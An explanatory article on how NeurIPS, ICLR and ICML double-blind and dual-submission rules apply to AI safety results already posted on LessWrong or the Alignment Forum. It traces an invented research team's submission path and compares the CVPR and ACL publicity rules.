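# Double-Blind Review and AI Safety Results Already Posted on Public Forums

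## Why do forum posts and double-blind review come into conflict?

Machine learning researchers publish most of their important results at yearly conferences rather than in journals. Three of the main ones, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), use double-blind review, which hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also post their results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a blog, often under their own names and well before any conference has reached a decision. If they also submit those results to a conference, a reviewer who has seen the post may already know who wrote the paper.

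The problem is wider than AI safety. Machine learning researchers in general post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, usually on the repository arXiv and under their own names. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it takes place. A forum post, meaning a public write-up on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a blog, may accompany a paper or stand alone. It also tends to start a conversation in which the authors answer questions under their own names.

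### One paper's way through a conference

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML each have one deadline a year for their main papers, and the organisers do not give extensions. The review period runs from that deadline to the accept or reject decision. The dates below come from the conferences' calendars.

| Conference | Full paper due | Decision | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 |
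| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 82 |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | about 3 May 2027 | about 101 |

Teams can quickly resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. A team that NeurIPS rejected on 24 September could submit the full paper to ICLR the next day if it had met ICLR's earlier abstract deadline, and a team that ICLR rejects in December can try ICML in January. A repeatedly rejected paper can therefore spend most of a year under review, while anything its authors have posted about it stays online.

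Authors submitting a paper to NeurIPS in 2026 had to enter an abstract and all their names by 4 May on OpenReview, the website on which all three conferences run submissions and reviews. After that date they could reorder the names but not add or remove any. By 6 May they had to upload a PDF with at most nine pages of main text and no author names. The organisers therefore know who the authors are, but the reviewers are not supposed to. If a paper breaks the rules, for instance by identifying its authors, the organisers can desk-reject it, meaning they reject it without judging its merits.

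Reviewers are other researchers, many with papers in the same round. They bid on the papers they want to read, and an area chair oversees each paper's reviews and recommends a decision. NeurIPS (2026) tries to keep people from reviewing papers by authors they are close to. OpenReview hides a paper from reviewers who share an affiliation from the past three years with one of its authors, and family members, doctoral advisers and recent co-authors also count as conflicts of interest. The listed conflicts do not include having read the authors' blog or argued with them in its comments. This matters more in a small field, where the people best able to judge a paper may well follow its authors online.

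The authors saw their reviews on 22 July. They could answer each one in up to 10,000 characters but could not upload a revised paper. From 27 July to 3 August they discussed the paper in writing with the reviewers and the area chair. The reviewers and area chair then had another week to talk without the authors. The decision came on 24 September, before the conference in December.

ICLR conducts more of its review process in public. Reviews are publicly visible as soon as ICLR releases them, and anyone with an OpenReview login can then comment under their own name. After the decisions, ICLR reveals who wrote every submission, including the rejected ones. This is de-anonymisation by policy, but the term also covers cases where an author's identity comes out by accident or because somebody searched for it.

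The main conferences are archival, which means that an accepted paper becomes the version of record, so its authors cannot publish the same work elsewhere. Most workshops are non-archival, so authors can present work there, often at an early stage, and still publish it later.

### Two rules with different purposes

Double-blind review is meant to make reviewers judge the work and not the people behind it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires reviewers to evaluate submissions "only for their contents". A reviewer who knew where a paper came from might read one from a famous laboratory generously and one from an unknown independent researcher with suspicion. Experiments have studied how often this happens. Double-blind review also hides reviewers' identities from authors, so that reviewers can criticise a paper without becoming targets of resentment. ICML forbids authors even to try to identify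 their reviewers.

The dual-submission rules address a different problem, which is authors sending the same or substantially similar work to two archival venues at once, or resubmitting work that is already published. One reason to forbid this is that reviewers are scarce, and if two conferences review the same paper, one set of reviews is wasted. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues make this complaint about thin slicing, a closely related practice in which authors split one piece of work into several very similar papers. They describe a large volume of submissions that burden the review system without necessarily advancing the field, and they blame generative AI tools for making the problem worse.

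The other reason is that researchers could get credit twice for one finding. They get jobs and grants partly on their publication lists, where two archival papers reporting the same finding would both count. NeurIPS does not state this reason explicitly, but its test suggests it, since the organisers may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental.

A forum post raises two separate questions: whether the work has already been published, and whether reviewers can tell who wrote it. The dual-submission rule covers the first and double-blind review the second, but they are easy to confuse because both seem to be about work that has "already appeared". A team that sends one anonymous paper to two conferences breaks the dual-submission rule without revealing its identity. If a team instead describes its result on a blog under its members' names, it takes up no reviewer's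 time and gains no second archival publication, but it may have told the reviewers who wrote the paper.

### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and it has since hosted much discussion of AI safety. Anyone can open an account, but moderators check every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. Under a 2026 policy, LessWrong also requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into labelled blocks, and it automatically rejects posts that score too high on its detector for such text.

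The Alignment Forum is smaller and more selective. It opened in October 2018 for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The LessWrong team runs both sites on a shared codebase and database. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 Q&A, about 50 to 100 members could post directly and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. People were likely to become members only after several existing members had become excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally was not enough.

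Anything a member publishes on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, and a member or administrator who likes a LessWrong post can promote it to the Alignment Forum. Non-members can also submit directly to the Alignment Forum, which promises them a decision within three days. It publishes the post on LessWrong in the meantime and leaves it there whatever the decision is. This matters for an author's anonymity because the work is public as soon as it is submitted, even though the process can look like submitting to a journal.

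Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. An upvote roughly means that the reader wants to see more like it. Users can also cast strong votes, and LessWrong gives more voting power to people with more karma, so a post's score is usually higher than the number of people who voted on it. Comments have a second scale for agreement, which lets a reader reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Alignment Forum posts also have a separate score, which changes when people with voting rights on that forum vote.

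Karma affects who sees a post, since the front page ranks recent posts by both age and score. The moderators also pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 there were more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half opened the email. A curated post with its authors' names at the top therefore reaches a large audience in a day or so, and some of those readers presumably review for machine learning conferences.

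The comments on a forum post are the part closest to peer review. Experts can point out a missing control or an earlier result, and the authors can reply publicly within the hour. But nobody has to read the post, and no editor makes sure that the difficult part gets checked. A conference at least assigns reviewers to every paper that isn't desk-rejected.

### Why safety researchers post there

Speed is the most commonly cited reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. The ICLR and ICML calendars match that figure, and NeurIPS takes longer. Writing a paper also takes time. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that somebody who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

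In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a website because they expected it to allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". At least one user thinks it has worked, though that user had already chosen the forum. *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post by the machine learning professor David Krueger, urges safety researchers to write for academic venues. Replying to the post, the user, who had recently moved from neuroscience, called waiting for formal review "an insane slowdown" compared with getting it in the comments. The user also argued that experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public, so readers of the posts get far more of the analysis.

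Researchers also post on forums because of the audience. Much safety research happens at AI companies and non-profits, and some is done by people with no institution. The forums are free to read, and outsiders can join in without a university address or a conference ticket. Krueger's post also gives less flattering reasons. When Krueger asked non-academic researchers why they did not publish in machine learning venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

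Forum posts and double-blind review come into conflict because researchers who want both quick comments and a recognised credential post a result on a forum and also submit it to a conference. Most universities and funders don't recognise a high karma score as a credential. In *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement of a planned peer-reviewed journal for the field, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay write that forums and preprint servers avoid the slowness of formal review at the expense of "quality certification and institutional legitimacy".

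### An April post and a May deadline

In an invented example, Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss work at a small non-profit on interpretability, which is research into what happens inside trained AI models. They find a pattern of internal activity in a language model that predicts when the model is about to refuse a request. On 14 April 2026 they publish the result on the Alignment Forum under their own names, with graphs and a link to their code. Because Moreau is a member of the forum, the post appears immediately, both there and on LessWrong. It gets a good score and about forty comments, one of which points out a missing control experiment. The team runs the control, repeats the work on a second model, and decides to submit a paper to NeurIPS, whose deadline is 6 May, 22 days after the post.

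Researchers who have already posted their main result on a forum first need to know whether the paper is eligible for NeurIPS. If NeurIPS counted the post as a publication, the paper would be a dual submission. This question is separate from whether a reviewer might recognise the authors.

The post will stay online throughout review with three names on it, and the team would like to keep answering comments, give a talk, and perhaps mention on social media that the paper is under review. A conference could prohibit all of this publicity with an anonymity period, a span before and during review in which authors may not post or discuss a named version of their paper. None of the three conferences has one, so the team has to find out how much it may say and where.

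Finally, NeurIPS asks for "new and original research", and a reviewer who comes across the April post may think somebody else has already done the work, without realising that the post and the submission have the same author. The post could also count against a rival group that submits a similar result in May. Reviewers would have to decide whether the post is prior work that the group should have built on, or contemporaneous work, which appeared too close to the deadline to be a reason for rejecting a submission.

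## Can work already posted on a forum be submitted to NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML?

Authors can almost certainly submit forum-posted work to all three conferences, although none of their rules mentions LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. NeurIPS accepts papers whose authors have posted named versions on personal websites or social media. ICLR's dual-submission rule exempts papers that have appeared on websites without peer review. ICML has the narrowest wording, since its 2026 call for papers mentions preprint servers and workshops but not blogs. Authors therefore have to infer whether it allows forum posts.

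ICML may also have changed its rules for 2027. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) announces that the 2027 call is out. A team aiming for the January 2027 deadline should check that call before relying on the 2026 rules.

### Is a forum post a publication?

NeurIPS will not reject a paper because a preprint naming its authors is on arXiv, another online repository, a personal website or social media. A researcher's own blog is plainly a personal website. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are harder to classify, but as shared sites where people post and argue, they are close to social media. It would be odd for NeurIPS to accept a paper whose full text is on its authors' website but refuse one because its main result appeared in a shorter forum post, even if someone could argue that such a post isn't a preprint.

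The NeurIPS dual-submission rule doesn't bar work posted on a forum either, because it applies to archival submissions. A forum post isn't the version of record, and LessWrong lets its users publish the same work in a journal or at a conference.

ICLR forbids papers that are identical or substantially similar to work already published, accepted for publication or under review elsewhere, but it exempts papers that have appeared on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)". LessWrong fits that description. The ICLR rule is about papers accepted for a conference or journal, and the Alignment Forum doesn't accept papers for either. A strict reader might still object that its founders wanted it to provide a faster form of peer review and that its members choose which outside posts to promote.

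ICLR allows authors to put their papers on "archival repositories such as arXiv" during review. "Archival" here seems to mean only that arXiv keeps papers permanently. It doesn't make arXiv an archival venue for the purposes of dual submission, so permission to post there is not permission for dual submission.

ICML bans submissions of "previously published" work, which most naturally means work published by a conference or journal. On that reading, a forum post doesn't rule out submission. The dual-submission clause explicitly exempts only work presented at workshops without published proceedings, but the ban can't cover everything already public, because the same call lets authors post their papers on arXiv.

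Two other ICML documents support this reading. Under ICML's author instructions, the existence of "technical reports published on the internet or elsewhere" does not breach the double-blind policy, even though reviewers may be able to work out from them who wrote a paper. This is the closest ICML comes to describing a forum post, though it concerns anonymity and not prior publication. ICML's ethics rules treat recent work by the same authors as prior work but exempt a preprint of the submission itself. The same exemption should cover a post that is an early version of the paper.

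Neither ICLR's nor ICML's policy fully covers forum posts. ICLR's exemption for websites means that a post does not count as a publication, but its assurances about anonymity mention only arXiv. ICML's assurance about anonymity covers reports anywhere on the internet, but its dual-submission clause does not mention websites. In both cases, authors have to reason by analogy with arXiv. The analogy is good because arXiv papers and forum posts are both public, usually carry their authors' names and have not gone through formal peer review.

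| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2027 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public versions that the rules mention | arXiv, other repositories, personal websites, social media | Websites without peer review, such as arXiv | Preprint servers such as arXiv; technical reports on the internet |
| Post on a personal blog | Explicitly allowed | Fits the exemption for websites | Allowed by inference |
| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Allowed by close analogy | Fits the exemption for websites | Allowed by inference |
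| Earlier workshop paper | Allowed if the workshop is non-archival | Allowed if the workshop has no proceedings | Allowed if the workshop has no proceedings |
| Mention of the authors' own public version of the paper | Authors may leave it out | Authors must not refer to it explicitly | Authors must not refer to it |
| Citation of the authors' other work | Third person | Third person | Third person |
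| Same paper under review at another archival venue | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Papers made public after the decision | Accepted papers; rejected ones if the authors opt in | All papers, with authors' names | Accepted papers; rejected ones if the authors opt in |

### How should the paper refer to the post?

Authors who cite their own earlier work in an anonymous paper have to write as if someone else had done it. NeurIPS suggests "In the previous work of Smith et al." instead of "In our previous work", and ICLR and ICML also ask for the third person. A citation to Smith then doesn't show that Smith wrote the new paper, because researchers often build on other people's results.

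Citing the earlier work in the third person doesn't help when the submission is the same piece of work. Suppose Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss, the team in the invented example, wrote in their submission that "Moreau and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity that predicts refusals". They would have to present the same pattern, with the same graphs, as a new discovery. A reviewer would conclude either that Moreau's team wrote the submission or that somebody had copied their earlier work. This is probably why all three conferences have a separate rule for a public version of the submitted paper.

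NeurIPS has the most relaxed policy of the three. Authors may submit work already available as a preprint without citing the preprint. They aren't banned from citing it, but leaving the citation out is clearly safer, since NeurIPS also desk-rejects papers that identify their authors.

According to ICLR's FAQ, a nearly identical version on arXiv does not violate the anonymity policy, provided the authors "do not refer to it explicitly". At ICML, a submission must not refer to a version that the authors have posted online under their names, or plan to post before the decision. That rule isn't limited to preprint servers, so it would also cover a full write-up on LessWrong.

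Many forum posts are harder to classify because they report only part of what later becomes a paper. ICLR says that authors who have put paper A on arXiv and are submitting a follow-up, paper B, should cite paper A in the third person, as they would any related work. But a post might contain only the first of a paper's five experiments, which makes it neither a nearly identical version of the paper nor a separate earlier one. ICLR does not say how much a post and a submission have to differ before authors should cite the post.

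If a submission presents the post's main claim as its own contribution, the post is an early version of the paper and the authors should not cite it. If the authors instead treat the claim as established and investigate a further question, the post is earlier work, which they should cite in the third person. This is a reasonable test that fits the examples the conferences give, though none of them states it.

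If a submission overlaps substantially with its authors' earlier published papers, ICML also requires them to cite those papers without revealing their identities and explain how the new work differs. If this rule applied to an early version of the submission, it would contradict the ban on referring to that version. The two rules are consistent only if "published" again means published by a conference or journal.

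The organisers know that some submissions have already been posted publicly and have written rules for them, so leaving out a post need not mislead them. It can still feel dishonest, particularly to people used to forums where linking to earlier discussion is good manners. Once a conference accepts the paper, the authors put their names on the final version and no longer need to hide their connection to the post.

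### What must stay out of the submission?

The conferences hold authors responsible for what they upload and what it links to, but not for everything a reviewer could find with a search engine. A post that names the authors is therefore acceptable, while a footnote linking to it could get the paper desk-rejected.

ICLR desk-rejects any paper that reveals an author's identity in the main text or supplementary material. NeurIPS also applies its anonymity rule to code and linked pages, and authors must ensure that reviewers can browse those pages anonymously. ICML rejects papers that reveal their authors "explicitly or implicitly". This presumably refers to clues that authors could reasonably have removed, rather than a distinctive writing style or an unusual research topic, since ICML accepts that reviewers may identify authors from outside material.

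A forum post often links to a public code repository, and authors may reveal their identity by copying that link into the paper. According to ICML's peer-review FAQ, a link that exposes a GitHub username violates the double-blind policy and may lead to desk rejection. Authors can instead upload a copy of the code. ICML asks them to remove names and licences from it, presumably because a licence file often names the copyright holder. ICML also accepts an anonymous GitHub repository if the authors use a branch that they won't change after the deadline.

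NeurIPS lets authors upload code and data in a ZIP file of up to 100 megabytes. At ICLR, code in the supplementary material becomes public along with the paper. To keep their code out of public view, authors can wait until the discussion opens and send the reviewers and area chairs a link to an anonymous repository.

Acknowledgements cause a similar problem. A commenter who spotted a missing control deserves thanks, but naming them may lead reviewers to the post. NeurIPS and ICML tell authors to leave acknowledgements out of the submission, and ICML also excludes grant numbers. ICML wants authors to thank other contributors in the final version, after acceptance. The team has to decide early whether a commenter has done enough to become an author, because all three conferences restrict additions to the author list after the abstract deadline.

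The same care applies when authors answer their reviews. If a reviewer asks a question that the team has already answered under its forum post, the team should copy the substance of that answer into its response instead of linking to it, and remove anything that identifies the people in the original exchange. NeurIPS forbids links in responses, except that authors may send the area chair an anonymised link to code when reviewers have asked for it. ICML excludes links that identify the authors, links to personal websites and shortened links.

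ICML objects to shortened links because they could log a reviewer's IP address. ICLR allows authors to link to a demonstration only if the link is completely anonymous and the host website does not track visitors, since tracking could reveal who the reviewers are. An interactive graph on the team's own website could therefore identify both the authors and the reviewers.

ICLR allows some clues to the authors' identity. If the authors won a public challenge, they may name it and give their ranking, even though the leaderboard could show who they are. ICLR tells reviewers not to look for the authors there. This supports the view that a paper need not be impossible to trace, but a challenge ranking is evidence of how well a method works, and a link to the authors' forum post could rarely be justified that way.

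### When does sending work to two places break the rules?

Dual submission means submitting the same paper to two archival venues. Posting a result on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum doesn't count, and neither does posting it on a forum and sending it to one conference. NeurIPS forbids authors to submit a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it, and may desk-reject the paper at any point in the process if they do. ICLR also enforces its dual-submission rule throughout the review period.

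The abstract deadline for ICLR 2027 was 18 September 2026, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions. A team still waiting to hear from NeurIPS therefore had to register an abstract with ICLR or miss the round. Neither conference's dual-submission clause specifies whether an abstract alone counts as a submission.

ICML answered the equivalent question for its 2026 round by requiring that no other conference be reviewing a paper, or have accepted it, by ICML's full-paper deadline. That deadline came after ICLR announced its decisions, so authors had time to withdraw a paper from one conference or the other. If NeurIPS and ICLR take the same approach, registering an abstract is harmless as long as the team uploads the full paper only after a rejection. Authors who want certainty would have to ask the organisers.

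Workshops are safer, and safety researchers often use them for early results. A team can post a result on a forum, present it at a workshop without published proceedings and then submit a full paper to any of the three conferences. NeurIPS tells reviewers who recognise a paper from a workshop not to mention the workshop version in their reviews, so that they don't reveal the authors' identities to other reviewers. Some workshops do publish proceedings, and the exemption would not apply to them, so the team needs to check.

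Thin slicing is a bigger risk for people who publish in instalments. Nobody would object if a researcher wrote five forum posts about one line of work, each adding an experiment. Turning each post into its own conference paper would be thin slicing, and Agarwal and colleagues tightened ICML's policy on concurrent submissions for 2026 to discourage it.

NeurIPS may reject both papers if authors submit two very similar ones in the hope that one will get in. It also forbids authors to submit the same paper to two of its tracks. ICLR's dual-submission rule covers substantially similar papers whether they are sent to the same ICLR round or to different conferences.

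ICML relies more on disclosure. Authors with several related submissions must cite and discuss each one in the others, and supply anonymised copies for the reviewers. ICML suggests that two papers should cite each other if someone skimming them side by side would wonder how they differ or what one adds to the other. If an author hides the overlap, ICML may desk-reject all of that author's submissions, even if the paper is substantively different from the ones it fails to cite.

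The rule against slicing work into several papers could affect a forum author who treats a series of posts as separate findings. Moreau's team could not safely submit the result from its first model as one paper and the repeat on a second model as another, because reviewers would probably decide that either paper made the other too incremental. A single paper containing both experiments avoids the problem. The earlier post doesn't count as a slice because it was never a submission.

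### Do forum authors face any other barriers?

Researchers who have published only on forums may run into ICLR's new submission limits. If no author of a paper has published at one of the major machine learning venues on ICLR's list, each of its authors may have only one such paper in that round. ICLR also caps everyone at 20 papers. If authors exceed either limit, ICLR desk-rejects their papers at random until they are within it.

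A highly rated LessWrong post doesn't help an author qualify, but having a co-author with a paper in one of the listed venues does. That co-author would ordinarily have to register to review at least three papers. Papers without a qualified author are exempt, so newcomers get a lower quota but don't have to review.

All authors also need an OpenReview profile. OpenReview activates a new profile automatically if the person has an institutional email address, but otherwise moderation can take up to two weeks. An independent researcher who decides to write a paper ten days before the deadline may therefore not have an active profile in time.

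### When does ICLR reveal the authors' names?

ICLR reveals the authors' names after its decisions. The papers, reviews and comments then stay on OpenReview, and authors cannot delete them. NeurIPS instead lets authors choose whether to publish a rejected paper with their names. They have two weeks after the decision to opt in, and the paper is shown as rejected if they do.

Withdrawing from ICLR after the full-paper deadline does not avoid this, because ICLR moves the paper to a public list of withdrawn submissions and reveals the authors' names immediately. ICLR deletes papers withdrawn before that deadline. A team that received bad reviews on 5 November 2026 and withdrew the same day would lose its anonymity about six weeks earlier than if it waited for the decision on 16 December.

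ICLR also uses "archival" in two senses. It describes all submitted papers as archival "for scientific purposes", meaning that they stay on the record, but it classes rejected papers as non-archival and lets authors submit them elsewhere. A rejected ICLR paper is therefore much like a forum post. It is public, names its authors and can still be submitted to another conference, though it also has its reviews attached.

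If a team has already posted the work under its own names, the release reveals little about who did it. Forum readers can also see the reviews, though, which may be unwelcome if they are scathing. The risk is greater for someone who posts on LessWrong under a pseudonym, because ICLR would attach the name on their OpenReview profile to a paper that readers may recognise from the post. Withdrawing the paper would not undo the connection.

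ICLR warns first-time submitters that even rejected and withdrawn papers remain public with names attached, and it advises anyone unsure whether their paper is ready to keep working on it. On forums, by contrast, people often post half-finished work to get corrections.

### The April post under each set of rules

By the NeurIPS deadline of 6 May, Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss have added a control experiment and a second model to the result they posted on 14 April. NeurIPS can review the submission, because a public version with their names on it is not a reason for rejection and the forum is not an archival venue. The team does not have to cite the post.

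The post links to the team's code under Moreau's username, so the team uploads an anonymised copy instead. The team also deletes the sentence thanking the commenter who suggested the control, and replaces "as we showed in our post" with a plain description of the experiment. If Weiss has no institutional email address and no OpenReview profile, Weiss should apply for a profile by 20 April, less than a week after the post went up, to allow two weeks for moderation before the abstract deadline of 4 May.

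Suppose NeurIPS rejects the paper on 24 September and the team has registered an abstract with ICLR. The post still fits ICLR's exemption for websites without peer review. Whether the team may cite it depends on how ICLR would classify the two versions. The paper adds a control and a second model, but its central claim is the same as the post's, so the team would do better to treat the post as an early version and not mention it. Citing it in the third person would make the paper look like an independent replication of Moreau's work.

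If none of the three has published at a listed venue, this is the only such paper that any of them can submit to ICLR that year. They can revise it during the public discussion, which NeurIPS did not allow. But ICLR will reveal their names in December even if it rejects the paper.

After a rejection on 16 December, the team has 37 days until ICML's deadline of 22 January 2027. Two public versions now name the team, the forum post and the ICLR submission with its reviews. Under ICML's 2026 rules, neither should make the paper ineligible. ICLR treats its rejected papers as non-archival, and nothing in ICML's dual-submission clause suggests a forum post counts as a conference or journal publication. The ICML submission must not refer to either version.

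Only for ICML would the team have to infer whether the post counts as a publication. There is strong reason to infer that it does not, because ICML allows arXiv papers and accepts that technical reports elsewhere on the internet may identify their authors. A short email to the program chairs would still be worthwhile if the 2027 call leaves the point open. At all three conferences, the team can leave the post online but can't freely promote the paper while it is under review.

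## What may authors say in public while a paper is under review?

NeurIPS limits how much authors may promote a paper during review, and ICML forbids them from advertising it as an ICML submission. ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 contain neither rule. An ordinary forum post under the authors' own names should be safe at all three conferences. Most of the doubtful cases arise at NeurIPS, which doesn't define how much promotion is too much.

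### What each conference forbids

NeurIPS warns that "aggressive advertising of papers under submission may be deemed a violation" of its double-blind policy, but it gives no examples. The stated purpose of its rules offers some guidance. Authors should be able to put a public date on their work and share it promptly, as long as review stays blind. One announcement is enough to date and share the work, so a team that announces its paper once is in a much stronger position than a team that keeps reposting it until the decision.

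NeurIPS also tells authors not to write "Under review at NeurIPS", or anything similar, on a public version of the paper.

ICML, by contrast, lets authors post preprints and give talks about submitted work, but "under no circumstances" may they advertise it as an ICML submission before they hear the decision. ICML lists this offence alongside plagiarism and collusion, and gives talks and social media as examples of where it might occur. The rule applies to audiences of any size but doesn't limit the amount of publicity, so a thread that a million people read appears to comply if it never mentions ICML.

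ICML's ban starts at submission, so read strictly, it doesn't cover a post from the week before in which a team says it plans to submit there. But that statement would still be online during review, and leaving it up would be a needless risk because the team could easily delete it.

The ICLR guidelines don't mention advertising, social media or naming the conference. Authors must also follow ICLR's separate codes of conduct and ethics, so a team planning a lot of publicity should check those too. OpenReview gives each paper under review a citation with a title and link but no authors. If a forum post included that link, any reviewer who read the post would learn who wrote the paper. ICLR's desk-rejection rule covers only the submission, so it is unclear what the organisers would do. A well-meaning reader could also reveal the authors by linking to the forum post in a public comment on OpenReview.

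Someone who reads a LessWrong post in April may not know whether its authors have submitted the work anywhere, but if the post mentions NeurIPS, a NeurIPS reviewer can expect to see the work among the submissions. Heavy promotion is also harmful because it increases the number of reviewers who have seen the work and may persuade them that it is important before they read the paper.

### How the rules apply to forum habits

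In the table, "judgement" marks cases that the written rule leaves to the organisers.

| What happens | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 author guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors publish a plain forum post | Allowed by close analogy | Allowed by inference | Allowed |
| Authors add a social media thread | Judgement: one thread is probably fine | Allowed if it doesn't mention ICML | No rule |
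| A newsletter features the post | Judgement, especially if the authors asked for it | Allowed if the authors don't present the work as an ICML submission | No rule |
| Moderators promote the post | Judgement: probably fine | Allowed on the same condition | No rule |
| Authors say where they submitted the paper | Forbidden on a public version of the paper; judgement elsewhere | Forbidden during review | No rule, but it helps reviewers identify them |

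NeurIPS accepts preprints that authors post on social media, so a social media thread does not by itself break the NeurIPS rule. Paid promotion would be harder to defend, as would a coordinated burst of posts from a whole laboratory while reviewers are reading. These are guesses about what NeurIPS would consider aggressive, and a program chair might judge differently.

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML explains what happens when someone other than the authors promotes a submission. The nearest guidance comes from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which used to ban authors from promoting their submissions on social media at all. The ban did not technically cover posts by a university press office, friend or colleague, but for its 2023 conference CVPR urged authors to ask such people not to post, and it reserved the right to investigate anything that looked like a loophole.

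By that standard, authors have done nothing wrong if a newsletter editor finds their post and features it. But if they pitched it to the editor, they are advertising through someone else.

Promotion by moderators is similar. If LessWrong's moderators curate a post, their email to subscribers could easily reach more reviewers than the authors' own thread. But it would be harsh to call this advertising by the authors, since they don't choose which posts are curated. Authors who are worried about this could ask the moderators to wait until the paper is accepted or rejected. The automatic copying of Alignment Forum posts to LessWrong is even easier to defend, since CVPR did not count arXiv's automatic tweets about new papers as promotion by the authors.

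Authors can also name the conference by accident. If a reader asks in the comments whether the team is submitting to ICML, a public "yes" is hard to distinguish from announcing it in the post. The same goes for listing the paper as "under review at ICML" on a personal website. CVPR lets authors mention submissions in job applications, if they do so confidentially and to a small group, but not on public websites. That seems a sensible rule to follow elsewhere too.

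Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss, the team in the invented example, can keep answering comments under all three sets of rules. ICML explicitly allows them to give a talk, and NeurIPS would probably not call one ordinary talk aggressive. They should not announce on social media that the paper is under review, or should at least avoid naming the conference.

### Why CVPR banned social media promotion and then stopped

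NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML use a fairly relaxed form of blind review, which theoretical computer scientists call "lightweight" double-blind reviewing. The computer science blogger a3nm defends this compromise in *Double-blind reviewing* because reviewers no longer see a famous name on the first page, and authors who fear discrimination can choose not to post a preprint.

Some conferences restrict authors further. In 2024 the database conference SIGMOD asked authors not to publicise their submissions or upload them to preprint servers, though it still accepted papers that were already online. a3nm objects that such rules can affect a whole field, because authors may avoid posting preprints altogether in case they later have to resubmit to a stricter conference.

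CVPR has tried both approaches. Its rules come from PAMI-TC, a technical committee that puts motions to a vote of conference attendees. The committee's *List of Approved TC Motions* includes a 2014 decision that a submission does not break the double-blind policy if people can identify its authors only by looking outside the paper, such as through a web search. A year later, voters banned authors from discussing submitted papers with the media before acceptance. In some later years, authors could still post about a preprint on social media if they didn't call it a CVPR submission. ICML has much the same rule today.

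In 2021 CVPR's voters decided this was a loophole. CVPR's *AUTHOR GUIDELINES* (2021) introduced a "social media silence period" from 19 October 2021 to 2 March 2022 for the 2022 conference. The organisers went slightly further than the motion by starting the period four weeks before the submission deadline, because they expected authors to promote their papers just before any ban began.

The organisers worried that publicity could favour groups with large followings, because reviewers who see many people praising a paper may conclude that it must be good. They did not want to stop experts from reading new work early, so authors could still use arXiv. Authors could also build a project website if they didn't post its address on social media, and could put a video on a platform like YouTube if they made it unlisted and turned off the comments.

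These rules would have made it hard for authors to discuss their work on forums. CVPR prohibited posts "to social media or elsewhere" that people could link to a specific submission, a ban that presumably covered LessWrong. It also warned authors against answering other people's posts about their work, even under a pseudonym, if readers could tell who was replying. Moreau's team posted 22 days before the NeurIPS deadline, so the post would have fallen inside a CVPR-style silence period. If the team had kept silent, the commenter who noticed the missing control experiment might never have had the chance to see the work.

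The ban lasted for two conferences. In June 2023, 22 researchers proposed a repeal, which passed by 626 votes to 418, according to CVF's *CVPR 2023 Voting Results* (2023). They argued that "fair enforcement is not possible", according to PAMI-TC's meeting notes. Authors had to keep quiet, but colleagues at their institutions and influential people outside computer vision could still promote their papers. The proposers concluded that only well-known authors still got publicity.

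This is a good argument against a ban that applies only to authors, but it doesn't address the organisers' original worry, because well-known authors presumably get even more attention when they can promote their own papers. The two sides disagreed partly about whether a rule that only partly works is better than no rule, and 40% of voters wanted to keep the rule.

Since the repeal, authors can post about their papers but cannot name CVPR until the decision. The media ban remains. CVPR asks authors not to argue over the wording, and its 2026 guidelines give the program chairs "nearly arbitrary powers" to interpret the policy. The guidelines strongly discourage authors even from posting a paper with a note that they will submit it to CVPR. ICML's wording does not cover that case.

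### The ACL anonymity period

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, went further than CVPR by restricting preprints themselves. From 2018 it had an anonymity period, during which authors could not put a named version of their paper online. The period started one month before the submission deadline and lasted until the authors withdrew the paper or received a decision.

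The rule defined a version of a paper by its scientific content. A paper with a different title and structure still counted as a version, and so did an abstract. A forum post summarising the main result would almost certainly have counted too.

Authors could submit work they had posted before the anonymity period began, but they had to tell the program chairs and could not update the posted version. ACL wanted to prevent "flag planting", in which researchers post a rough placeholder to claim an idea and fill in the details later. It also asked authors not to advertise the earlier version on social media.

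Under this rule, Moreau's team would have had to publish its post before 6 April to submit by 6 May. It then could not have added the missing control experiment to the post until the decision on 24 September. The rule therefore favored teams that finished early and made it harder to correct public results, even though getting results corrected is one of the main reasons to use a forum.

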